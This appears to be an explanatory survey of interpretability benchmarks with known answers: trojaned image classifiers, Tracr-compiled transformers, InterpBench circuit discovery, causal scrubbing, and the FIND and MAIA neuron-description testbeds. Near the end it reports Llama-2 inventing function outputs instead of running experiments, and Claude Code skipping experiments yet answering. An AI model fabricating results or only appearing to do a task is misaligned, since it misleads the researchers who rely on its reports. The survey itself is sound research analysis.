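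The main test evaluated methods that generate images from scratch to bring out a chosen answer. People looked at the images a method had produced for a trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best overall of the seven existing methods adjusts the internal state of an image generator until it draws a patch that causes the wrong answer. The team developed two variants of it, one of which searches for combinations of natural images instead of drawing new ones. They judge these methods much more practical for debugging than saliency maps, but still see a lot of room for improvement.

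Some methods may fail the test even though they describe the network correctly. The network still responds to the ordinary features of a cicada, so a method that looks for whatever raises the cicada score may draw wings and legs, which wouldn't help anyone pick the fork as the planted trigger. On the other hand, the multiple-choice format makes the test easier than looking for an unknown bug, because people choose from eight candidates and can recognize a trigger they might never have named without the list.

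## Transformers built to run a known algorithm

Zhang and colleagues set an image classifier's weights by hand, so they knew how it worked internally. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) automated setting the weights for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a short program into a transformer that runs it.

### From a program to weights

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them. Attention layers, which consist of one or more attention heads, move information between tokens. They alternate with MLP layers, which process each token separately.

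Tracr's programs use a language called RASP, whose operations correspond to these layers. An elementwise operation computes a value for each token from values already stored there, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation picks a set of tokens for each position and averages a value over them, as an attention head does. The following program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

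```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x, the compiled transformer writes these values into the residual stream:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x (first MLP layer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs (second attention layer) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

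The first attention layer does nothing, because the program begins with an elementwise operation and a transformer begins with attention. The first MLP layer uses a lookup table to compute is_x, which is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. The second attention layer gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones, averaging is_x over them. At position 3 this gives (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. The last MLP layer does nothing.

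To find the weights, Tracr builds a graph of the program's operations and lists every value that each one can take. It translates each operation separately into a hand-designed MLP or attention block, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. In the example, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Attention weights can't be exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the underlying scores by 100 to make the unwanted weights negligible.

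Ordinary training would not produce a network like a compiled transformer. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction, whereas trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions (superposition). Anyone who prints the compiled network's residual stream can read the computation from it, and an unsound method might do well by exploiting this simple structure. Many components of language models also make one next word somewhat likelier than another, a kind of computation that RASP can't express. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled transformers a minimum bar.

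"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" also describes training a compression of the residual stream to make the networks more realistic. The program above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The compiled network had used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a token, while the compressed network seems to have stored the position as a single number. The program then no longer described exactly how the network computed its output.

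### Methods that search for circuits

Circuit-discovery methods treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge from u to v means that u's output is part of v's input. The methods try to find the edges that carry out a task. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, a language model has to continue "John and Mary went to the store, and Mary gave the milk to" with "John". Most methods compare the network's activations on a clean input like this one with its activations on a corrupted input, which for IOI is a sentence with three unrelated names.

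Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a method called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph H and works backward from the output. At each edge e, it replaces the activation that the edge carries with the corrupted one, and removes the edge permanently if

D(H without e) − D(H) < τ.

D measures how far the output is from the full network's, usually as a KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The user picks the threshold τ. Subnetwork probing instead uses gradient descent to learn which nodes or edges to keep, with a penalty for keeping many.

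ACDC has to run the network once for each edge it considers. Edge attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect of every edge from gradients. In the notation of Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the score of an edge is

s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v,

where x_u and x′_u are the clean and corrupted activations of u, and L measures performance on the task. The gradient comes from the clean input. A variant with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean activations, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels.

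Each method keeps more or fewer edges depending on its settings. To score a method, researchers plot the share of true edges it finds against the share of false edges it includes at each setting, and compute the area under the curve (AUC). A perfect method scores 1, and ranking the edges at random scores about 0.5.

### ACDC on two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the fraction program, a program that reverses a list, and three circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in small language models. For each network, they replaced activations with either corrupted activations or zeros.

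| Task | AUC with corrupted activations | AUC with zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction of "x" (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |

The score of 0.200 is better than it looks, because ACDC returns a limited number of circuits and Conmy and colleagues fill the gaps between them pessimistically. Under this rule, a method that returned a single circuit with half of the true edges and half of the false ones would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

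ACDC recovered both compiled circuits exactly when it replaced activations with zeros, so its low scores with corrupted activations can't be due to the circuits being impossible to find. The low scores show that ACDC can fail with corrupted activations, the setting Conmy and colleagues prefer because zeros can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use. The compiled programs are also a poor guide to which setting to choose, since zeros gave worse results on all three language-model tasks. However, the answer keys for those tasks are less reliable, because the people who found the circuits may have missed some edges and included others by mistake.

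The corrupted inputs can also cause failures. Some components of the compiled networks respond only to a token's position, so their output is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing that output with the corrupted version changes nothing, and ACDC would discard these components. Conmy and colleagues noticed this and randomized the positions in the corrupted runs. On an ordinary network, they would have had no known correct circuit to compare against, which is how the problem was revealed here.

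Conmy and colleagues also tested each method on a null model, a small transformer with shuffled weights. Each method's circuits came much closer to the target behavior in the trained network than in the shuffled one. But subnetwork probing made some progress on the shuffled network too, especially when removed activations were replaced with zeros. They take this as a sign that subnetwork probing is more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

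### InterpBench

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted transformers with a known circuit but trained weights, so in *INTERPBENCH* they built on interchange intervention training. An interchange intervention runs a network on one input while giving one of its components the activation it would have on another input. Researchers match each component of a compiled transformer to a component of a new one, make the same swap in both, and train the new network to give the same output as the compiled one. For example, if they run the fraction program on x, a, c, x but take is_x from the input a, a, a, a, the compiled transformer outputs zero everywhere, and the new network must too.

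This procedure never intervenes on components of the new network that have no counterpart. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2, where only the first node belongs to the circuit. Suppose the nodes compute 3x + 2, x and −x, and the network adds them up. The output is always correct, and swapping the first node's value has exactly the intended effect. But the other two nodes also affect the output. If x is 1 and the second node is given its value for x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8.

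Gupta and colleagues therefore added a "strictness loss", which penalizes the network during training if swapping the activations of components outside the circuit makes its output incorrect. Many of those components had large effects without this loss, but in the 16 main models trained with it, swapping any one of them changed the output on at most 9% of inputs, and usually on none.

InterpBench has 86 models. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them, and another 59 use programs from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs generated with language models. The last is a transformer trained to follow a simplified version of the IOI circuit. For the 69 models added after the original experiments, the training swaps several components outside the intended circuit at once, because swapping them one at a time would not reveal a component that takes over when another is disturbed.

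To check realism, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of compiled and InterpBench transformers with those of a transformer trained in the ordinary way. For the fraction program, the KL divergence from the ordinary weights was 6.87 for the compiled transformer and 0.16 for the InterpBench one. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of transformer, disabled the components it rejected at various thresholds, and recorded the accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies of InterpBench models had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. Both results are improvements over Tracr, but the ordinary transformers were equally tiny and performed the same toy tasks, so the checks are weak evidence that InterpBench models resemble language models.

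### How the methods scored

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models and compared their AUCs. The effect size in the table is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
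| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level probing and plain edge attribution patching, but it had no clear advantage over edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC and the integrated-gradients method are equally good on the benchmark. A p-value of 0.099 is not enough to establish that, although the effect size suggests that any difference is small.

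The p-value for edge-level probing is surprisingly low for an effect size of 0.541. Gupta and colleagues report using an unpaired test, which would give a p-value of about 0.7 here. The reported values fit a paired test, which compares the methods model by model. If they used a paired test, ACDC beat edge-level probing fairly consistently, but by small margins.

The scoring also handicaps node-level probing. The method selects nodes, and the test counts an edge as selected if both its nodes are. Suppose the true circuit is A → B → C. If the method correctly selects all three nodes, the test also counts A → C as selected and scores it as a mistake. Node-level probing's low scores are therefore weaker evidence against the method than the small p-value suggests, though this handicap can't fully explain them.

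### Would a method that fails here fail on a language model?

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis". They argue that if a method can't recover the circuits in InterpBench's models, it won't give faithful results on leading language models. This is the easy-case argument, so it holds only if InterpBench's models are easier for the method.

These models are probably easier to interpret than ordinary transformers in most respects. Each is small and performs only one task, and *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, describes the tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits. But Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained each model until it passed every check. They suggest that the small gradients explain the poor results of plain edge patching and subnetwork probing, which both use gradients.

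This is plausible because gradients shrink as the network becomes more certain. If a network gives the right answer a probability of p, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to that answer's score is p − 1, which is −0.5 for p = 0.5 but only −0.0001 for p = 0.9999. Small gradients don't change the ranking of the edges if they shrink all the edge scores equally, but they can distort it if they are uneven, for example if a few inputs on which the network is less certain dominate the average. Integrated gradients help because they include points closer to the corrupted input, where the network is less sure of its answer.

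The success of the integrated-gradients version on the same models supports this explanation. It also serves as a positive control, showing that a method can find the right answer in these models. The failure of plain edge patching is therefore good evidence of a real weakness in the method, and it refutes the claim that the method works on any transformer. It is much weaker evidence about language models, which are rarely so certain of the next word. Researchers could test the explanation without a language model by stopping the training of InterpBench models earlier and checking whether plain edge patching improves.

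Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, report figures that bear on the easy-case argument, although they collected them for another purpose. They ran plain edge patching on ten InterpBench models and measured how often the circuits it found gave the same answers as the full network. The average was 26% on one model, 59% on another and at least 95% on the other eight. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, it was 90%. The integrated-gradients version reached at least 99% on all ten InterpBench models and 98% on IOI. Plain edge patching was worse in both settings, but its worst failures on InterpBench greatly exaggerated the problem on GPT-2. (A circuit can give the right answers without being the true one, so this is only a partial test.)

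Gupta and colleagues exempt sparse autoencoders from their argument. They did not test any, because the models are so small and have so few features that the results would mean little. If a small model can be an unfair test of sparse autoencoders, it can also be an unfair test of other methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) mentions a continuing concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. This concern applies to passes as well as failures.

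### How good is the answer key?

InterpBench's circuits are correct in the sense that replacing the activation of one component outside the circuit with its value on another input, or with its average, hardly ever changes the output. But in a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, replacing the activation of a typical component outside the circuit with zeros changed the output on 75% of inputs. In a model that detects spam, zeroing a component inside the circuit had no effect.

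Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations, that the circuits are not entirely true and that zeroing is unreliable. Both may be right, because the strictness loss allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant. For example, a network could compute 3x + 2 with a circuit that computes 3x and an outside node that always outputs 2. Swapping in that node's activation from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero makes the answer wrong. Whether the node belongs to the circuit depends on whether a circuit should include constants. A method that uses zeros would include the node and lose points even though it described the network correctly, so its failure would be an artifact of the testbed.

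The answer key is also less certain when several components change at once. Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% for the 14 models that classify tokens. For the fraction program, an output counted as right if it was within 0.05 of the original, and accuracy fell to zero. Only 29% of its outputs were within 0.1, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations together may push a network into unusual states, and this could also happen in a language model. But a circuit that can't do the task on its own is an awkward standard of correctness for methods that score circuits by how well they do it alone.

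Geng and colleagues found another problem with the lists of edges. InterpBench's own evaluation keeps or replaces whole nodes, but when they kept only the listed edges, some of what the circuit's nodes contribute could be lost. To reproduce the circuit's behavior exactly, they kept every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, which raised the number of edges from 30 to 587 in one model. Many of the extra edges may be unimportant, but a method would lose points for including one that matters. The ten models they studied are not among the 16 in the original comparison, so it is unclear how much this problem affected the published scores.

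Edges missing from the answer key can't explain all the errors methods make. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counted the edges that three methods got wrong on 16 InterpBench models. Its own method, CircuitLasso, had the same average number of errors as edge patching with integrated gradients on 11 models, and differed by at most one edge on the other five. Between 72% and 81% of each method's errors were listed edges it failed to find. Those failures could still be artifacts of the answer key if the trained network doesn't use some of the listed edges, so the next step would be to test this by intervening on the missed edges directly.

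One failure in the original comparison seems to come from ACDC itself. On a model that checks whether the length of each word is odd or even, every method except plain edge patching beat ACDC. Those methods were all tested on the same network against the same answer key, so an error in the key is unlikely to explain ACDC's lower score, though its settings might. Gupta and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

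Newer projects use the same circuits for other purposes. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels 163 components in 84 of the circuits with the roles they play in the original programs, to test whether language models can explain what each component does. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a model to recognize circuits and adds new pairs of networks and tasks, because InterpBench has too few to train on. According to the paper, there is no established way to get provably correct circuits for real transformers, so researchers have little choice but to use constructed ones. Training on constructed circuits is riskier than testing on them, however, because a model could learn to recognize peculiarities of InterpBench, such as its small gradients.

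### Testing the tests of a hypothesis

Researchers who have a hypothesis about a network can check it with causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They write the hypothesis as a graph and match its nodes to parts of the network. They then replace activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. For example, if a node supposedly records only whether a number is greater than 3, its activations for 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. The hypothesis passes if the network's average loss stays the same.

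*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests causal scrubbing on small hand-written graphs. The method worked well in the first experiment, where a graph adds four digits in a certain order and 24 hypotheses describe the possible orders. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, random labels had a loss of 68.2, and the loss rose as the hypotheses got further from the truth.

In two other experiments, scrubbing accepted a false hypothesis. In the simpler one, the input is two bits, and the right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The graph returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing then keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, which makes the graph's output random. The output is still right half the time, so the average loss stays at about 0.5 and the hypothesis passes.

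The other graph is better than chance. It adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the graph ignores the last entry. Scrubbing replaces this entry with one from another list:

- In half of the cases the entry stays the same, and the error is still 2.
- In a quarter it changes from 1 to −1, which cancels the graph's mistake and reduces the error to 0.
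- In a quarter it changes from −1 to 1, which increases the error to 4.

The average error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, the same as before. Random labels gave an error of 6, so the graph was clearly partly correct, but the test could not detect that the hypothesis was wrong.

This cancellation is possible because the graph makes mistakes. If its sums were correct, the error would rise from 0 to 1, and the hypothesis would fail. Using squared error would also reveal the problem, because the average rises from 4 to 6. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs because the changes are obvious there. It makes no claim about how often errors cancel in trained networks.

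Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two hypotheses that describe the same input-output behavior. If part of a network sorts a list, the hypothesis that it sorts passes no matter which sorting algorithm that part uses. This is a problem only if someone takes the pass as support for a particular algorithm. One commenter on the post suggests treating causal scrubbing as a check of a single prediction, which can be correct even if the hypothesis is false.

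Geng and colleagues looked for similar errors in faithfulness scores, which measure how closely a circuit reproduces the network's output when all activations outside it are replaced. They altered known circuits to get many candidates of equal size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the higher score also matched the network's answers more often on new inputs. When the replacements were activations from other inputs, the worse circuit scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench model, and in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs across four language-model tasks. Replacing activations with zeros was much less reliable, with error rates of up to 70% on InterpBench.

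Many of these mistakes are minor. In the InterpBench pairs that the score ranked wrongly when it used activations from other inputs, the two circuits differed by a median of about half a percentage point. With only 100 test inputs, some of that difference may be due to chance. The score also compares whole probability distributions, while the check counts only matching answers, so their rankings can reasonably differ. But in 1,138 of the 4,787 wrongly ranked pairs, the circuit that the score ranked higher was worse by at least 5 points.

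Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replacements, which change the inputs that the circuit itself receives. To test this, they restored some of the original activations outside the circuits in 100 wrongly ranked pairs. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking, and the reversal also held on new inputs. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and some restored 80% of the eligible groups of connections, which makes any circuit behave more like the full network. But in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough to reverse the ranking.

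## Known functions as tests of automated neuron description

A circuit shows which components carry out a task, but not what each one does. Researchers usually describe each component's function in words, and because large networks have so many units, they increasingly use language models to write the descriptions. Known-answer tests of these descriptions are harder to score than tests of circuits, because a description can be partly right. For example, "names of months" and "words about the calendar" both fit a unit that responds to "March" and "April", and testing the unit on an input such as "Tuesday" would help decide between them.

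Most later work builds on the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The team ran text through GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers, and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the passages that activated it most, with the activation written next to every token, and asked for a short description. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that they drew the passages from a pool of 60,000 and gave GPT-4 five per neuron. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text, then correlating the predictions with the real activations.

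*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same approach to the latents of sparse autoencoders. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

In these procedures, the language model works from a fixed set of examples. If all five passages are about Christmas, it can't test whether the neuron also responds to Easter. Other researchers therefore use agents, which choose their own inputs, look at the outputs, and run further experiments before writing a description.

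### Nineteen puzzles

Bills and colleagues tested their procedure on 19 "neuron puzzles" with known answers. They designed each puzzle by hand, as an artificial pattern of activations that fits a chosen description. The language model only has to recover that description from the pattern. A person also attempted the puzzles, as a baseline.

Lee and colleagues later used the puzzles to compare ways of presenting the activations. The original prompt lists every token with its activation and averages 2,338 tokens. Their shorter version shows the plain passage followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron strongly, and averages 959 tokens. They used a model to convert each description and the true answer into vectors, then measured the cosine similarity between them. GPT-4 scored 0.856 with the original prompt and 0.866 with the shorter one, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.842 and 0.850. The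 standard errors were about 0.005, so the differences between prompts are barely distinguishable from chance.

A score of 0.86 out of 1 is hard to interpret because even poor descriptions can score well above zero. When GPT-3.5 used the original prompt to describe randomly chosen neurons of GPT-2 XL, its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.817 to GPT-4's, although neither model can describe most of those neurons well. A useful baseline would be the similarity between a description and the answer to a different puzzle. Without it, readers can't tell from the averages how many of the 19 puzzles GPT-4 solved.

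Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a similar test of a method called SASC. SASC's makers built functions that measure how close a text is to a key phrase, such as "contains sarcasm", and SASC had to recover the phrase. It succeeded for 88% of the functions, and for about 67% when they added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could search. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures are too high, because the text SASC searched came from the same dataset as the key phrases. With a real neuron, nobody knows in advance which texts will contain what the neuron responds to.

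### Over two thousand functions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger testbed of 2,275 functions. An agent can run each function on inputs of its choice but can't look inside it.

| Kind of function | Number | Example | Complications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numeric | 1,000 | x ↦ ax + b | Noise, two formulas combined, random values on one interval, or a small network that imitates the formula |
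| String | 1,000 | "apple" ↦ "elppa" | Two operations in a row |
| Concept | 200 | High for words about plants | Two concepts at once |
| Relation | 75 | Country ↦ capital | "Undefined" for part of the inputs, such as countries in Asia |

The complications imitate behavior that researchers have found in real networks. For example, a neuron may respond to two unrelated concepts, or a network may do badly on one region of its inputs because of a bias in its training data.

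For numeric functions, the agent has to write code g that approximates the true function f. It succeeds if

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. For string functions, the agent's code has to give exactly the right output on test inputs. Written descriptions of strings, concepts and relations get a multiple-choice test instead. A grading model reads the agent's description and three examples, one from the described function and two from other functions of the same kind, and picks the one that fits. It does this ten times per function, so a useless description should score about 1/3.

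GPT-4 was the best of the four models that Schwettmann and colleagues tried in 2023. It succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions. On string functions, it scored 0.23 by exact code and 0.82 by multiple choice. For concepts and relations, the team also tried starting the model with ten inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated.

| GPT-4's multiple-choice score | Own experiments only | Ten supplied inputs only | Both |
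| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The paper's headline result is that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, but this figure depends heavily on the scoring. Weighting GPT-4's scores by the number of functions of each kind gives a failure rate of 42% if the string functions are scored by multiple choice, and 68% if they are scored by exact code.

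Guessing also inflates the multiple-choice scores. If the description is enough to identify the answer in a fraction k of the tests and the grader guesses in the rest, the score is k + (1 − k)/3. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to k = 0.34, and a score of 0.82 to k = 0.73.

### Wrong descriptions that pass

One of the numeric functions is

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2,

which stays at 9.7 until x is about 3, falls steeply, and stays at 0.7 from about 9 onward. GPT-4 ran it on every whole number from −50 to 50 and so had all the data it needed. But it wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0, and its code returns 0.7 at x = 0, where its own first experiment had returned 9.7.

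This description gets the function's only interesting feature wrong. If the test inputs are spread evenly, its error by the formula above is still about 0.04, well below the limit of 0.1, because the function is flat nearly everywhere and the code matches it there. An agent can also pass while missing a corrupted interval. Suppose f(x) = x except between 90 and 100, where the testbed returns values near zero. The description "f(x) = x everywhere" has an error of about 0.07, so it passes.

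The multiple-choice test has a similar weakness. FIND has 25 plain relations and two versions of each with an exception, such as "country to capital, except in South America". Schwettmann and colleagues found that the agent almost always missed the exception, but its descriptions of these functions scored slightly higher than its descriptions of the plain relations. Only two of the ten tests involve the exception. Even in those two, a grader given the description "maps countries to capitals" may pick "Peru ↦ undefined" over "ruby ↦ red", because only the Peru example is about a country.

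These passes result from how the testbed is designed. GPT-4's score of 0.78 on relations is decent evidence that it can identify the general rule, but it is no evidence that it can find exceptions, which matter most to someone looking for a hidden bias. The paper suggests including more tests from the corrupted region, which would help. For numeric functions, researchers could score the agent separately on the interval where the function changes.

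### The "road transport" function

Unlike the numeric functions, the concept functions have no exact formula. FIND implements them with Vicuna-13B, an open language model. For the "road transport" function, the instructions tell Vicuna to return 1 if a word is related to road transport and 0 otherwise. The function's output is

p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers.

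GPT-4 tested the function on 25 words. The function returned 0.98 for "car" and "bus", 0.95 for "motorcycle", 0.54 for "scooter", 0.41 for "bicycle" and 0.13 for "train". It returned less than 0.002 for boats, airplanes and helicopters. GPT-4 described the function as responding to "ground transportation vehicles".

This differs from the label, but the label doesn't fit the outputs perfectly either. Bicycles are a form of road transport, yet the function gives them less than one half. "Motor vehicles that use roads" fits the 25 words better than "road transport" does, but a scorer who compared it only with the label would mark it down for being narrower. Schwettmann and colleagues asked Vicuna to follow the label, but the agent studied the function defined by Vicuna's actual outputs, so a description can differ from the label and still be right.

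GPT-4's description is still wrong regardless of the label, because trains are ground transportation vehicles and GPT-4 had already seen the function return 0.13 for "train". The word "vehicles" is also a guess, since GPT-4 never tried a word like "highway" or "traffic light". Anyone who doubts a description can check it by running the function on words for which the description and the label predict different outputs.

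The labels' reliability varies by concept. To check them, people listed ten words associated with each of the 140 basic concepts. The functions returned 0.85 on average for these words and 0.08 for words that belonged to other concepts. The average for associated words was 0.79 for "road transport" but only 0.38 for "hiking" and 0.40 for "proteins". The function for "the relationship of an element to its class" returned 0.71 even for unrelated words. A failure on a function whose label fits poorly is weak evidence against an agent, because a correct description of the outputs might not mention the label's concept.

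An agent's score rarely drops much when its description differs slightly from the label. Among the other 139 concepts, about seven concern transport in general or travel by air, rail, sea or space. If the wrong options come from randomly chosen concepts, only about one test in ten includes a word from any of these seven, so "ground transportation" and even "transportation" would score almost as well as "road transport". The team also tried asking GPT-4 to compare descriptions with labels directly, but this was no stricter. GPT-4 judged that "transportation" and "road transportation" describe the same function.

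### Which failures belong to the agent

Llama-2, an open model from Meta, often described functions without running them. When asked about a function for "journalism", it made up outputs of 0.8 for "dog", 0.4 for "tree", 0.6 for "car" and 0.3 for "house", and concluded that the function responded to physical objects. This would be an unsound way to describe a function even if there were faults in the label, the grader or the wording of the question.

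Llama-2 may have failed because it didn't know how to run the function, which would be a fault of the interface, but Schwettmann and colleagues tried several sets of instructions and reported results for the best. The failure therefore shows that Llama-2 couldn't work as an agent in a setup like this one, but not that it can't interpret data. The larger version of Llama-2 scored 0.61 on concepts when the team supplied ten inputs with their outputs, but only 0.34, about chance, when it had to experiment by itself.

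GPT-4 scored low on concepts for a different reason. It ran the functions, but it tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or *The New York Times*. If one word in a hundred belongs to the concept, 25 words chosen at random will all miss it 78% of the time. When GPT-4 was given ten inputs that included two relevant words, its score rose from 0.56 to 0.89. This serves as a positive control, showing that the same model can describe these concepts once it has relevant words to work from.

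People who describe real neurons normally start by searching a large body of text for strong activations, and FIND did not include that step. GPT-4's score of 0.56 is therefore little evidence of how well it would do as part of a full procedure. It is still evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could explore an unknown function unaided.

### Synthetic neurons for images

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues used the same idea for image networks when they tested MAIA (2024), an agent based on a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA can look up the pictures that most activate a neuron, generate new pictures from a written prompt, and edit a picture to see whether the activation changes. It could, for instance, remove the dog from a photograph of a dog on a beach.

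To test MAIA on known answers, its makers built synthetic neurons that respond to chosen concepts. Atkinson and Feucht report that human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to those of MILAN, an earlier method that writes a description in a single step, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools. The human descriptions are a useful comparison because they show what someone can achieve with those tools.

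But a preference only shows which description judges think is better. If one method describes a neuron that responds to "dogs wearing hats" as "animals" and another as "dogs", judges should prefer the second, although both miss the hat. A method can win most such comparisons and still describe many neurons wrongly. The result supports the claim that experimenting helps, but it is weaker evidence of how often MAIA is right.

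### Agents that can look inside

FIND can't test claims about internal workings because it gives an agent only inputs and outputs. Schwettmann and colleagues call the abilities that FIND tests necessary but not sufficient, and point out that most interpretability research examines a network's internals.

Even for a single neuron, a description of the inputs that activate it leaves out its effects on the rest of the network. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation of its method in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that mention a concept from the claim that the network uses the neuron to process that concept. FIND can test only the first kind of claim.

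Newer black-box testbeds include *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), whose tasks include working out formal languages and the utility functions that economists use to model preferences. No one has published scores for 2026 models on FIND itself. The closest results come from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, which tests whether agents can explain what each component does in the InterpBench circuits described earlier. Its agent, HyVE, can inspect activations and intervene on them. For each component it forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it, and tries again if the hypothesis fails, up to three times.

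| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right type of component (of five) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Right description of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Share of code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

These numbers can't be compared with GPT-4's on FIND, because the task and scoring differ. The first row is less impressive than it looks, since 72 of the 163 components are of one type and an agent that always named that type would score 0.44. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model was often wrong or only partly right.

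GPT-5.4's low score for descriptions is partly due to errors in the code it wrote. On a sample of 17 components, human raters judged its planned experiments the soundest of any model's, but nearly half of its code crashed, often because it mishandled array shapes or the library for inspecting networks. Better tools might fix this without changing how the model reasons.

The same paper also tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the whole task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and never loaded the network in the other four. Unlike Llama-2 in 2023, Claude Code could skip the experiments without inventing data, because the agents receive five input-output examples, which are often enough to guess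 the task. Its correct answers therefore weren't evidence that it had understood the network.

Good results on these small circuits did not guarantee good results on a real language model either. The researchers gave HyVE ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and compared its descriptions with the roles they had found through their own interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on InterpBench, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a component as important because its activations pointed toward the right answer, without showing that the network used them. Ten components in one model are a small sample, but the reversal is large enough to make the InterpBench ranking a poor guide to performance on this circuit.

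### Answers that are already in print

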